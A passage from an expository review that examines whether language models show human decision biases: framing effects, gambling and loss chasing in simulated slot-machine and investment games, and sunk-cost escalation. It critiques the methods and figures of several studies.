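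These framing figures all come from one model, tested on one textbook scenario and one invented one. The difference between 0.619 and 0.787 could therefore reflect something particular to the logistics story, such as how serious a lost shipment sounds compared with a death. Bose calls the larger effect on new content suggestive. The contrast between the named and blind conditions is better supported, since it is large in both stories.

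### Does recognition matter?

Having seen a study in training doesn't always help a model reproduce the human result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through 12 classic studies and scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its answers supported the same conclusions as people's. For two of the studies, it also tested versions with the materials paraphrased or the names replaced by generic descriptions. Neither change moved the average score by more than about 0.05.

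They then asked two models to identify these studies. One study found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. gpt-oss-120B named that study in only 5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 named it in all of them, yet both scored above 0.99. The other was the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a stranger, who may send some back. Both models usually recognized it but reproduced its result poorly, scoring 0.35 and 0.29. Naming a study was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching its result.

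This counts against the view that models show human biases simply because they recognize the tests. It counts less against the imitation reading in general, because a model could have learned a pattern from text without being able to say where it came from. The rewritten versions also kept the structure, numbers and answer options of the originals, and neither study involved gambles.

Models can fail to match an experiment's results even when the experiment has been published. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from published papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers, whereas one half of the human data accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half.

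### New stories with the same numbers

Older models showed framing effects on problems very unlike the disease problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on management decisions that GPT-4o helped write for 200 situations. The average framing score was 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Chandramouli and Gernand's newer study used four topics: the disease outbreak, a reserve fund, the storm and a wildfire. Each topic appeared in both gain and loss wording, so a difference between topics can't explain the overall gap. In some runs, the models could also open up to four of seven cards before choosing. Each card had a line about one aspect of the two options, such as their cost or timing. The gap in the table is the percentage of sure choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

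| Model | Gap with no cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

The prompts didn't name any experiment, and three of the four topics had nothing to do with disease, so these effects survive some disguise. But every story still puts 600 of something at risk and offers to save a third of it for certain, which could be enough to trigger recall of the original problem.

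The cards shrank the gap in five of the six models. This doesn't show that information made the models less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. Those reasons alone might have led a model that had been gambling under loss wording to switch to the sure option. Together, the cards also described outcomes both as things saved and as things lost.

With cards, almost all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described as deaths. The models took the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, respectively, and in at least 96.7% of runs of every other scenario. They may have recognized the famous problem, but the word "die" could also explain the result, since a scenario such as a reserve fund losing money involves no deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. Testing the models on an invented deadly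 disaster with less familiar numbers would help to distinguish the two.

Each original scenario also had two mild paraphrases, with changes such as "will definitely be saved" in place of "are saved for certain". Across the three versions, the no-card gap varied by as little as 7 points in one model and as much as 50 in another. A model with a 7-point spread could have a steady tendency to gamble when it faces losses, but it is hard to say how strong that tendency is in a model with a 50-point spread, because the gap depends so much on the wording.

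The human comparison in the same study is weaker. In decisions that 198 students made after opening at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The students saw only the original four scenarios. The outbreak and the fund always came first and were worded as gains, while the storm and the wildfire came afterwards and were worded as losses. The difference could therefore come from the topics or from the students getting tired, and they did open fewer cards in the later scenarios.

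All six models had larger no-card gaps than the students, and four had larger ones than the 1981 participants. Imitation can exaggerate an effect if the model copies the majority's answer rather than the spread of answers. If 72% of people choose the sure option under gains and 22% do under losses, a model that always gives the majority's answer will choose it 100% and 0% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect something similar in their results, in which models often seemed to give the answer they predicted a participant would give, instead of varying as a group of people would.

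### Reasoning models and mirrored gambles

The blind results for gpt-oss-120B are close to zero, while Chandramouli and Gernand's six models showed large gaps even with no experiment named in the prompt. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120B reasons before it answers, while those six answered directly. Another is that Chandramouli and Gernand's prompt mentioned a decision-making study, which may have worked as a weak label. Running gpt-oss-120B on that prompt, with and without the sentence about the study, would help separate the two explanations.

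The main evidence that reasoning makes a difference comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared 20 models and found that whether outcomes were gains or losses swayed the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning ones. However, unlike the disease problem, its questions came from three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a mirrored version with losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 or a sure gain of 3,500, and its loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500.

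The two versions describe different outcomes, a sure gain of 3,500 and a sure loss of 3,500, rather than the same outcome in different words. The study counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice between them. A chooser who maximizes expected value will do this, taking the gamble in the first version, where it gains 4,000 on average, and the sure loss in the second, where the gamble loses 4,000 on average. Someone who dislikes risk might take the sure amount in both, which would count as inconsistent even though disliking risk in both cases is not confused.

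The result shows that reasoning models apply the same arithmetic to losses as to gains, which differs from the pattern in prospect theory. They might still answer the two wordings of the disease problem differently, especially since both plans have the same expected value.

The study also found that 360 people were less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models. This is partly due to how the study measured consistency. Its measure gives a perfect score to a group that splits evenly on every question, even if everyone is guessing, and the lowest possible score to a model that confidently takes the sure option in both versions. In the loss questions with stated odds, the curve fitted to people's choices was close to a 50% chance of either option.

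### The same odds in a request for advice

Reasoning models do respond to wording in at least one other setting. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. The prompt stated either the chance of success (for example, 60%) or the chance of not succeeding (40%), and the model advised "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Across seven models, the advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is one of the reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

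Answers changed from "yes" to "no" or the reverse in only 0.6% of cases. Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Chance variation can't account for the changes, because in a follow-up with three models, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to different wordings.

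When the researchers stated both probabilities in every prompt, the share of answers that changed fell from 34% to 7%, no higher than the disagreement between repeated answers. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability themselves and base their advice on it lowered the share only to 23%. The answers seem to depend on which probability the prompt states. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the changes, because subtracting 40 from 100 is trivial for these models.

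Differences between the tasks help reconcile the studies. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the model had all the amounts and odds, so it could calculate expected values and choose accordingly. Zhang and colleagues gave a probability but did not fully specify how much the person would value each outcome. A patient with a 60% chance of recovery might reasonably accept or refuse a treatment, and no calculation could settle the choice. This resembles the earlier finding that models are steady in stories with one clear rule and less steady when they have to weigh things up.

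Loss wording makes models more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but it usually makes them less willing to recommend a risky step in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. A tendency to take more risks whenever a prompt mentions losses can't explain both results.

A preference for whichever option sounds better might explain the results on both the disease problem and the advice scenarios. When the disease problem is worded in terms of lives saved, the sure option contains only good news, while the gamble includes the words "no one". When it is worded in terms of deaths, the sure option contains only bad news, while the gamble at least offers a chance that nobody dies. In the advice scenarios, "40% chance of not succeeding" makes the treatment or investment sound worse. As with survival and mortality rates, a model could have learned this preference from ordinary text. Nobody has tested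 this explanation on the two tasks together.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

A model's answers may change when a prompt is formatted differently, describes the same outcomes differently, or hints at what the experimenter expects. Researchers often treat all of these changes as one kind of instability, but it helps to separate them because each is evidence against a different interpretation of the biases.

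In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, two aspects of format affected the conversational models' choices: the order of the options and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, and asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. Sensitivity to format counts against the disposition reading, since an attitude to risk should depend on the gamble and not on how it is presented. Sensitivity to order doesn't support the imitation reading either, because the people in the same study hardly responded to order. The persona view also has difficulty explaining the order effect, because swapping the options doesn't change the character the model is playing.

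A model that responds differently to equivalent descriptions of a gamble has no single certainty equivalent for it, but the model could still have a humanlike disposition to gamble when facing losses. Such a disposition should produce a gap of similar size in every paraphrase, so Chandramouli and Gernand's wider spreads count against it for some models. The imitation reading is compatible with almost any spread unless its defenders commit to a prediction in advance.

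A prompt can hint at what the experimenter expects by naming a famous study or, more mildly, by saying what most people choose. If a bias appears only with such a hint, as gpt-oss-120B's framing effect did, it is not a standing tendency of the model, because it is absent in ordinary requests. This counts against the disposition reading for that model and that bias. A hint that has no effect counts against the imitation reading, or at least against the version in which a model reproduces whatever result it associates with an experiment's name. For example, naming Asch's study had no effect on the two Llama models.

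The imitation and persona readings are harder to tell apart here, because a script for how participants behave also describes a character. One test that could separate them would name the framing experiment but ask the model to choose on behalf of a real city, not as a participant. The bias should fade if it belongs to the participant's role, but remain if the experiment's name is enough to trigger it.

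## Gambling over many rounds

A gambler at a slot machine chooses again after every win or loss, so researchers can use repeated bets to look for chasing, which the single choice in a framing problem can't reveal. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models $100 and a simulated slot machine, and some of the models often played until they had nothing left. In November 2026 the researchers released a revised version with more models, more games, many new controls and a more modest claim about what the results mean.

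### The slot machine

The machine pays three times the bet 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. A $10 bet returns 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, so the player loses an average of $1, or 10% of the bet. The average loss is 10% for bets of any size, so a player who cares only about average winnings should leave without playing.

In each round, the model could bet or stop. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. The basic prompt placed the model at a casino and listed its balance and recent results. Lee and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five possible additions to this prompt, which were an instruction to set a target amount, an instruction to maximize rewards, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with every combination of prompt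 and betting rule, or 3,200 in all.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Mean rounds, variable bets | Mean loss per game, variable bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.31% | 7.6 | $7.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.50% | 27.5 | $51.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.31% | 5.5 | $11.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.12% | 48.06% | 3.9 | $27.00 |

The two small open models in the revised version differed more. With variable bets, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 72% of games and Gemma 2 9B in 5%. With fixed bets, each went bankrupt in less than 1% of games.

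Across the four models for which the revised version gives this breakdown, the bankruptcy rate with variable bets rose from 11.5% when the prompt included none of the five extras to 59.0% when it included all of them. The instructions to set a target and to maximize rewards raised it the most.

### Why bankruptcy alone doesn't reveal a bias

Suppose a player bets the whole $100 once and then leaves. They go bankrupt 70% of the time and walk away with $300 the other 30%, so they lose only $10 on average. They have not chased losses, because they never bet after losing.

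A player who always bets $10 can't go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and the chance of losing the first ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. With fixed bets, the four commercial models stopped after 1.8 to 5.8 rounds on average, so most of these games were too short to end in bankruptcy, whatever the model's attitude to risk.

Gemini often bet nearly its whole balance on the first round, which is reckless but isn't loss chasing, because it hadn't lost anything yet. Of its 769 bankruptcies with variable bets, 320 came on the first bet. A player can go bankrupt that early only by staking nearly everything, and 70% of such bets lose, so Gemini probably opened with one in about 320 / 0.7 ≈ 457 of its 1,600 games.

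Bankruptcy rates are also a poor guide to how much money the models lost. Gemini went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude but lost about half as much per game. Claude made small bets for a long time and staked a total of $483 in a typical game, counting each dollar every time it was bet. Ten percent of that is $48, close to what Claude lost.

To measure irrational play more directly, Lee and colleagues combined three quantities into an index:

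I = 0.4 × A + 0.3 × C + 0.3 × E

A is the average share of its balance the model bets. C is how often it raises its bet after a loss, and E is the share of bets of at least half the balance. With variable bets, the index ranged from 0.077 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.265 for Gemini, with Claude at 0.186 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.172. With fixed bets, no model scored above 0.042.

The player who bets $100 once and leaves scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 on the index, far above any model's average, without any chasing. Across the 32 prompts, the index correlated strongly with bankruptcy in every model (0.77 to 0.93), which the December 2025 version presents as a link between bankruptcy and symptoms of addiction. But bet size relative to the balance makes up 70% of the index's weight, and large bets cause bankruptcy directly, so the index and bankruptcy would correlate even in a player with no other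 bad habits.

### Did the models chase?

The December 2025 version also reports how the models bet after wins and losses. They raised their bets 14.5% of the time after one win and 22.0% after five in a row, compared with 7–10% after losses. They kept playing 81–89% of the time after wins and 76–80% after losses. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models chased both wins and losses, but mainly wins.

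The evidence for loss chasing is weak here. A gambler who plays to recover losses should be especially likely to continue after losing, but these models were slightly less likely to continue after a loss than after a win. The evidence for win chasing is clearer, but the models may just have been betting a steady share of their balance. Someone who always bets a fifth of their balance will bet $20 out of $100, and if a win brings the balance to $140, they will bet $28 next.

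The revised version counts it as loss chasing when a bet rises as a share of the balance, so a shrinking balance can look like chasing even if the bet stays the same. A player who loses a $10 bet from a $100 balance and bets $10 again has gone from betting 10% of the balance to 11%. In Llama's games, the share rose more steadily with variable bets than with fixed ones (its average rank correlation with round number was 0.44, compared with 0.11). But the variable games were about three times as long and usually ended in bankruptcy, so the shrinking balance could account for some of the difference.

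Lee and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for words such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these words were more common when the model chose its own bets. But a model can use such words without endorsing the idea they express. One of the paper's examples of loss-recovery language is GPT-4.1-mini's remark that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", in a sentence that goes on to warn against doing so. And when Claude wrote that several consecutive losses suggested a "cold streak", it may have been responding to the prompt, which could include a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses."

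### Holding the maximum bet equal

In the original comparison, a model that chose its own bets could also bet ten times as much as one with fixed bets. The revised version removes this difference. At a $70 maximum, for example, every bet was $70 in one group of games, while in the other the model could choose any amount up to $70. The table shows bankruptcy rates with all five extras in the prompt, from 50 games per condition.

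| Maximum bet | GPT-4o-mini, fixed → chosen | GPT-4.1-mini, fixed → chosen | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 12% | 8% → 16% |
| $30 | 0% → 20% | 2% → 40% | 12% → 66% |
| $50 | 4% → 26% | 30% → 56% | 66% → 84% |
| $70 | 0% → 40% | 2% → 56% | 20% → 62% |

The models went bankrupt more often in every case when they chose their own bets, even though they bet less on average. Part of the reason is that the GPT models often refused to play for high fixed stakes. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 bet, but in every game when it could choose the amount. Gemini played every game under both rules at $70 and still went bankrupt three times as often when it could choose.

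But the result depends on the additions to the prompt. With the basic prompt, neither GPT model ever went bankrupt under either rule, and at two of the four maximum bets, Gemini went bankrupt less often when it chose the amount.

To find out which freedom mattered, Lee and colleagues had Llama play under four rules.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Mean rounds | Mean bet |
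|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

Llama went bankrupt because it kept playing, not because it made enormous bets. This looks more like chasing losses than Gemini's opening bets do, but the option to make smaller bets could also explain it. Someone who has lost $37 and must bet $37 again would be risking more than half of their remaining $63, and might sensibly leave. If they can bet $5 instead, they risk much less by playing another round, so they may stay without wanting to win the money back. Letting the model lower its bet but never raise it would help separate the two explanations.

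### Letting the model set its own goal

Lee and colleagues tested goals more closely in an investment game. Each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three risky investments. For the open models, these were a 10% chance of nine times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times and a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10% on average, so a preference for the first can't come from maximizing expected value. In half the games, the researchers also prompted the model to set itself a target.

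| Model | Bankrupt without a goal | Bankrupt with a self-set goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Some of this behavior is instruction-following. A player who has $100 and a goal of $200 is sure to fail if they stop, so the goal gives them a reason to take a bad bet. The same problem applies to Dubedy's rich and poor gamblers, whose prompts also contained goals. But these models set their own targets, so a model could have chosen $100, which it already had, and stopped.

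The commercial models also raised their targets during play in about a third of the games with a self-set goal and almost never in other games. This strict count includes only amounts that a model explicitly called a goal or target or said it was aiming for. The increases were still more common in games with a self-set goal when Lee and colleagues counted only those made after the model had reached its old target. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its money to $200 and proposed aiming for at least $500 to provide a "buffer". The instruction to set a target doesn't explain why a model would set a higher one after reaching it.

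Ignorance of the odds explains only part of the gambling. Among slot-machine prompts with the same number of extras, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower. An instruction stating that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best had more effect. With bets of up to $70, it cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to 0% in Gemma, but Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%.

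### What happens inside the network

In December 2025, Lee and colleagues wrote that internal features controlled the models' gambling, and that models can adopt human biases "beyond simply mimicking training data patterns". If that were right, the evidence from inside the models would count heavily against the view that these biases are imitation.

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually, so researchers train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time. One feature might be active when the text mentions losing money. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) also describes steering, a way to test what a feature does. Researchers replace the list of numbers, h,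 with h + αd and see whether the model's output changes. Here d is the feature's pattern, or direction, and α sets how much of it is added.

The distinction between reading and steering matters because a feature can predict a bet without causing it. In the revised version, Lee and colleagues used 200 features to predict what share of its balance a model would bet, after removing the effects of the balance and the round number. The features accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. When the researchers steered the model along the direction derived from these features, its bets didn't change.

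They then built a direction from the model's own behavior by subtracting its average internal state before unusually cautious bets from its average state before unusually bold ones. Adding this direction raised both models' bets. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* had found a similar contrast in Gemma. The researchers asked the model to choose between gambles 3,000 times and built a direction from the internal activity that went with its preferences. Adding or subtracting this direction made the model take more or less risk on four other gambles, two of which involved losses. A direction built from words associated with risk and safety had little effect. What a model has learned about the word "risky" seems partly separate from what determines its choices.

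A direction that affects betting in several games would be better evidence of a general risk attitude. In Gemma, Lee and colleagues tested directions from one game on other games and got the predicted result in seven of ten main tests, one short of the eight they had required in advance. All three failures involved a wheel-spinning game that Gemma already played in 82% of rounds, which left little room for an increase. In Llama, the directions from the investment and wheel games had the opposite of the predicted effect, even in the games they came from.

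So steering shows that something inside the network causes larger bets, but it doesn't show why the model makes them. The steering direction could correspond to a desire to win, a habit of writing large numbers or a representation of how a bold gambler behaves. Gemma's direction did have a stronger effect after losses than after wins, but this is at most a hint of loss chasing, because the direction came from bold and cautious bets in general.

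The December 2025 argument against imitation fails for a related reason. Even a model that only copies gamblers from its training text must produce their bets through some process inside the network. Finding and adjusting that process therefore doesn't show whether the model learned it from stories about gamblers.

Lee and colleagues narrowed their claim in the November 2026 version. They now use "addiction-like" to describe behavior, and they call the evidence from reading internal states correlational. They present the steering result as an effect of one direction, without claiming to have found the mechanism that controls betting. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, partly because every game began with a fresh $100 and no memory of earlier games. The experiment therefore couldn't show a model repeatedly returning to gambling, as people with an addiction do.

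### Successive OpenAI models

Every bet on the slot machine loses money on average, but many of the gambles in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) were worth taking, so gambling more wasn't always worse. The study gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same kind of choices as 747 people. In each of 90 rounds, the player chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, then saw the outcome. Each model played 30 sessions and was told to maximize its points.

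A player who maximized expected value would have gambled in 55% of rounds. GPT-4.1 gambled at close to that rate, and about as often as the people did. GPT-4o gambled less often, and GPT-4 less often still. From the overall rate alone, we might conclude that GPT-4.1 was both more rational and more human than the earlier models.

The estimates of loss aversion don't fit either description. Wang and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices and found that λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 seemed to weigh losses only a little more than half as heavily as gains. If value rises in proportion to points, a player with that λ would accept an even chance of winning 40 points or losing 54, even though this gamble loses 7 points on average. The 54-point loss would count for only about 31 points (0.57 × 54), less than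 the 40-point gain.

Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models rely more on calculation, perhaps because training rewards answers that follow expected value. But a model that consistently followed expected value would have a λ of 1, not 0.57. The fitting procedure also didn't allow values below 0.5, so GPT-4.1's average is close to that limit and may not be precise. Marks and Vollberg's estimates for nine chatbots, most of them newer, were all higher, so a general trend towards ignoring losses is unlikely.

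GPT-4.1 was risk-averse in Mikaelson and colleagues' token test, unlike in Wang and colleagues' game. One possible reason is that luck tends to even out over the game's 90 rounds, which makes it more sensible to gamble on a good average. Another is that the game's prompt asked for as many points as possible. A disposition that depends on such details could still be real, but GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent for one gamble isn't enough to predict how it will play a long game.

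These models are all several generations old. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the models that played the slot machine date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models that follow expected value more closely might stop playing at once, but the effect of self-set goals is some reason to test this.

### Imitation, role or habit?

Because the setting is a casino, imitation is an obvious explanation for the models' behavior. In stories about gamblers, people often keep playing after they lose, and they rarely consider the odds of a slot machine and leave. They also talk about cold streaks and winning money back, as the models do.

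Lee and colleagues tested whether models copy betting behavior from the prompt by adding a sample game in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. With variable bets, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. The difference was small or absent in the other models, and Llama went bankrupt about 82% of the time after either example. Both examples also overstated the balance after a win, which made the escalating player look more successful and may have exaggerated Gemini's response. Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little of the gap between fixed and variable bets. That seems right for imitation of the prompt, but a model that had already learned how gamblers behave from thousands of stories might well be little affected by one more example.

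On the persona view, the opening line of the slot-machine prompt, "You are playing a slot machine game at a casino", makes the model act as a gambler. That line can't fully explain the behavior, because Gemini went bankrupt in about half of its investment games even without a goal, and the investment prompt doesn't mention a casino. But the investment prompt still casts the model as a player. A better test would be to ask the ordinary assistant to look after $100 of a user's savings and offer it the same bets. If it stopped gambling, that would suggest the bankruptcies reflect the player role more than the assistant's own dispositions.

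The best evidence that models have dispositions of their own is how differently Claude and Gemini lost their money. At the slot machine, Claude bet $17.60 at a time for an average of 27.5 rounds, while Gemini bet $44.80 for fewer than four. In the investment game without a goal, Claude chose the riskiest option in 1.6% of its decisions and Gemini in 88.1%. Claude was more cautious than Gemini in both games, as we would expect if each had its own style.

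Llama's bankruptcies at the slot machine did not predict reckless investing. It went bankrupt there more often than any other model, but it went bankrupt in only 7% of investment games without a goal, less often than every model except GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison with commercial models is imperfect, because open models such as Llama saw the riskiest investment at the top of the menu and commercial models saw it at the bottom.

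## Sunk costs and failing projects

A manager may keep a failing project going because so much money has already gone into it, much as a gambler chases losses. Suppose a town has spent $8 million on a ferry terminal that will cost another $3 million to finish and will then bring in $2 million. If the town finishes, it will lose $1 million more than if it stops now. Counting the $8 million doesn't change this difference, because the total loss is $9 million if the town finishes (8 + 3 − 2) and $8 million if it stops.

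In a sunk-cost test, one group of choosers gets this problem and another gets the same problem without the $8 million. The second group might read, for example, that a neighboring town donated the half-built terminal. Both groups then decide whether to pay $3 million for something worth $2 million. If 50% of the first group and 15% of the second choose to finish, the sunk-cost effect is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The 15% may have misread the figures or wanted a ferry terminal for other reasons, but these reasons should be equally common in both groups, so the subtraction removes them.

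The subtraction works only if the past spending gives the choosers no good reason to continue, but in real projects it often does. A town that spent $8 million presumably had some evidence that people would use the ferry. The work already done may also have made the rest cheap, as with the aircraft that was 90% paid for. And contractors may not want to work again for a council that abandons half-built terminals. An experimenter can rule out such reasons by stating the prospects in both versions of the problem, but stating them too plainly reveals the right answer.

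### No effect in plain tests

Bose ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120B, using stories about business projects. The sentence about past spending made no difference to the continuation rate in nine of the twelve combinations of label, content and persona. In the other three, the differences were 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019, or between one and three answers out of 160. The two negative differences mean the model was very slightly less likely to continue after spending money. The human effect in earlier research is about 0.35.

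However, the stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that acts on that statement will abandon the project in both versions, so the difference will be zero even if past spending would sway the model in a closer case. Bose took the human figure from earlier studies and didn't test people on these stories. People might also have shown a smaller effect after reading that statement.

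Other tests have also found little sunk-cost bias. Bose cites a 2026 comparison by Pagliaro, who tested eight models for eleven biases and found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in every model. Older models gave similar results. In 2024 tests by Malberg and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for framing.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used a problem with a less obvious answer, adapted from a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who read ten years of financial results and then put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment.

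Staw's participants were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. o4-mini showed a small difference in the opposite direction, giving a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen the division and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

Every version of this problem included the first $10 million, so the comparison measures the effect of responsibility, not spending. The prompt also included a warning to the responsible executive that senior management was watching and that keeping the job depended on sound judgment, which is a good reason to drop a failing division. Still, the model never gave more than $8 million of the $20 million to a failing division it had chosen, so there was little escalation that past spending could explain.

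### Copying behavior or copying advice

People often write about sunk costs, such as sitting through a terrible film because they had paid for the ticket, or finishing a law degree they no longer wanted because they were already in the third year. Under the broadest form of the imitation reading, models reproduce whatever people describe themselves as doing, so their choices should show some of this behavior. It is absent from plain tests, which is evidence against that form of the reading.

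A defender of that reading can reply that people often advise each other to ignore sunk costs. "Sunk cost" is so often followed by "fallacy" that a model could easily learn the advice better than the behavior. But textbooks also warn about framing effects and conformity, and when Bose named the experiments, gpt-oss-120B produced both but still no sunk-cost effect.

The defender could point out that the sunk-cost stories stated which option was better, whereas neither plan is better in the disease problem. This explains why the sunk-cost result differs from the framing result, but not why it differs from the conformity result, since the right answer in Asch's task is obvious. Perhaps the sunk-cost literature has no single example as famous as the disease problem or Asch's lines, so the model has no familiar response to imitate. That is only a guess, but the imitation account needs some explanation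 of this kind to cover all three results.

The absence of a sunk-cost effect isn't strong evidence for the disposition reading either, because a model that just compares future costs with future returns would also ignore past spending.

### Escalation under pressure

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials in all and got very different results when they changed the model's role. The table shows their main results for failing divisions.

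| The model's situation | Trials | Support for the failing division |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who chose the division | 500 | 23% of the new money |
| Investor who inherited the division | 500 | 26% of the new money |
| Adviser to an executive who wants to reinvest | 500 | Endorsed the plan in 0% of trials |
| Executive who decides after talking to an assistant | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
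| Two peers who decide together | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| Executive whose career and finances depend on the division | 2,000 | 69% of the new money |

The adviser's 0% is weaker evidence of resistance to sunk costs than it appears, because the model endorsed reinvestment in only 5.6% of trials even when the division was recovering. It seems to have rejected the plan for reasons that had little to do with failure or past spending.

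In the conversations, two instances of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before a decision. If deference to authority caused escalation, we would expect more escalation between an executive and an assistant than between peers, but there was less. Peers might instead defer to each other by settling on whichever plan one of them mentions first.

However, the published figures for these conversations are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that one of the divisions received an average share of the money of 0.462 with an assistant, 0.992 between peers and 0.487 overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the first two averages would give an overall average of about 0.73. Those two figures exactly match the escalation rates, so they are probably a copying error, and the true average for each group is unknown.

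In the prompt for the last row of the table, the executive had championed the failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce, and had to pay a child's college tuition. The model gave this division at least 60% of a new $50 million budget in 97% of trials.

Some of those pressures are reasons to fund the division regardless of past spending. An executive with stock options in one division and a tuition bill to pay may favor that division even if the company bought it last week. This is a conflict of interest, since the company would want the money to go elsewhere, but not necessarily a sunk-cost effect. Continuing may also protect the executive's career while harming the company, if colleagues would see giving up as a failure. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting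 sunk costs, which comes close to telling the model what experiment it is in.

The allocations are also oddly distributed. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half of the trials produced one of these two figures. An executive choosing freely would be unlikely to settle on $32.305 million repeatedly. The model, or the software that extracted its answers, may have been picking up numbers from elsewhere in the text.

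This experiment had no version without the past investment, so even if we accept the figures, we can't tell whether the money already spent affected o4-mini's choices. The experiment does show that the model can favor a failing division when a prompt gives its character enough reasons to.

### Persistence in longer tasks

In the business stories, the model usually reads about an investment and then makes one decision. Some models persist too long in tasks where they act many times.

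In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which they filled fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. Every turn, the game offered a different number of each animal, and a player who switched animals lost whatever was in the net. Sometimes the offers changed so much that it was better to start again.

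A half-full net is worth something, so staying with it can be sensible. Molinaro and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how much a player would gain overall by switching. They then estimated the gain at which each player was equally likely to switch or stay. For a perfect player this indifference point is 0, and a higher number means the player stays too long.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
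|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
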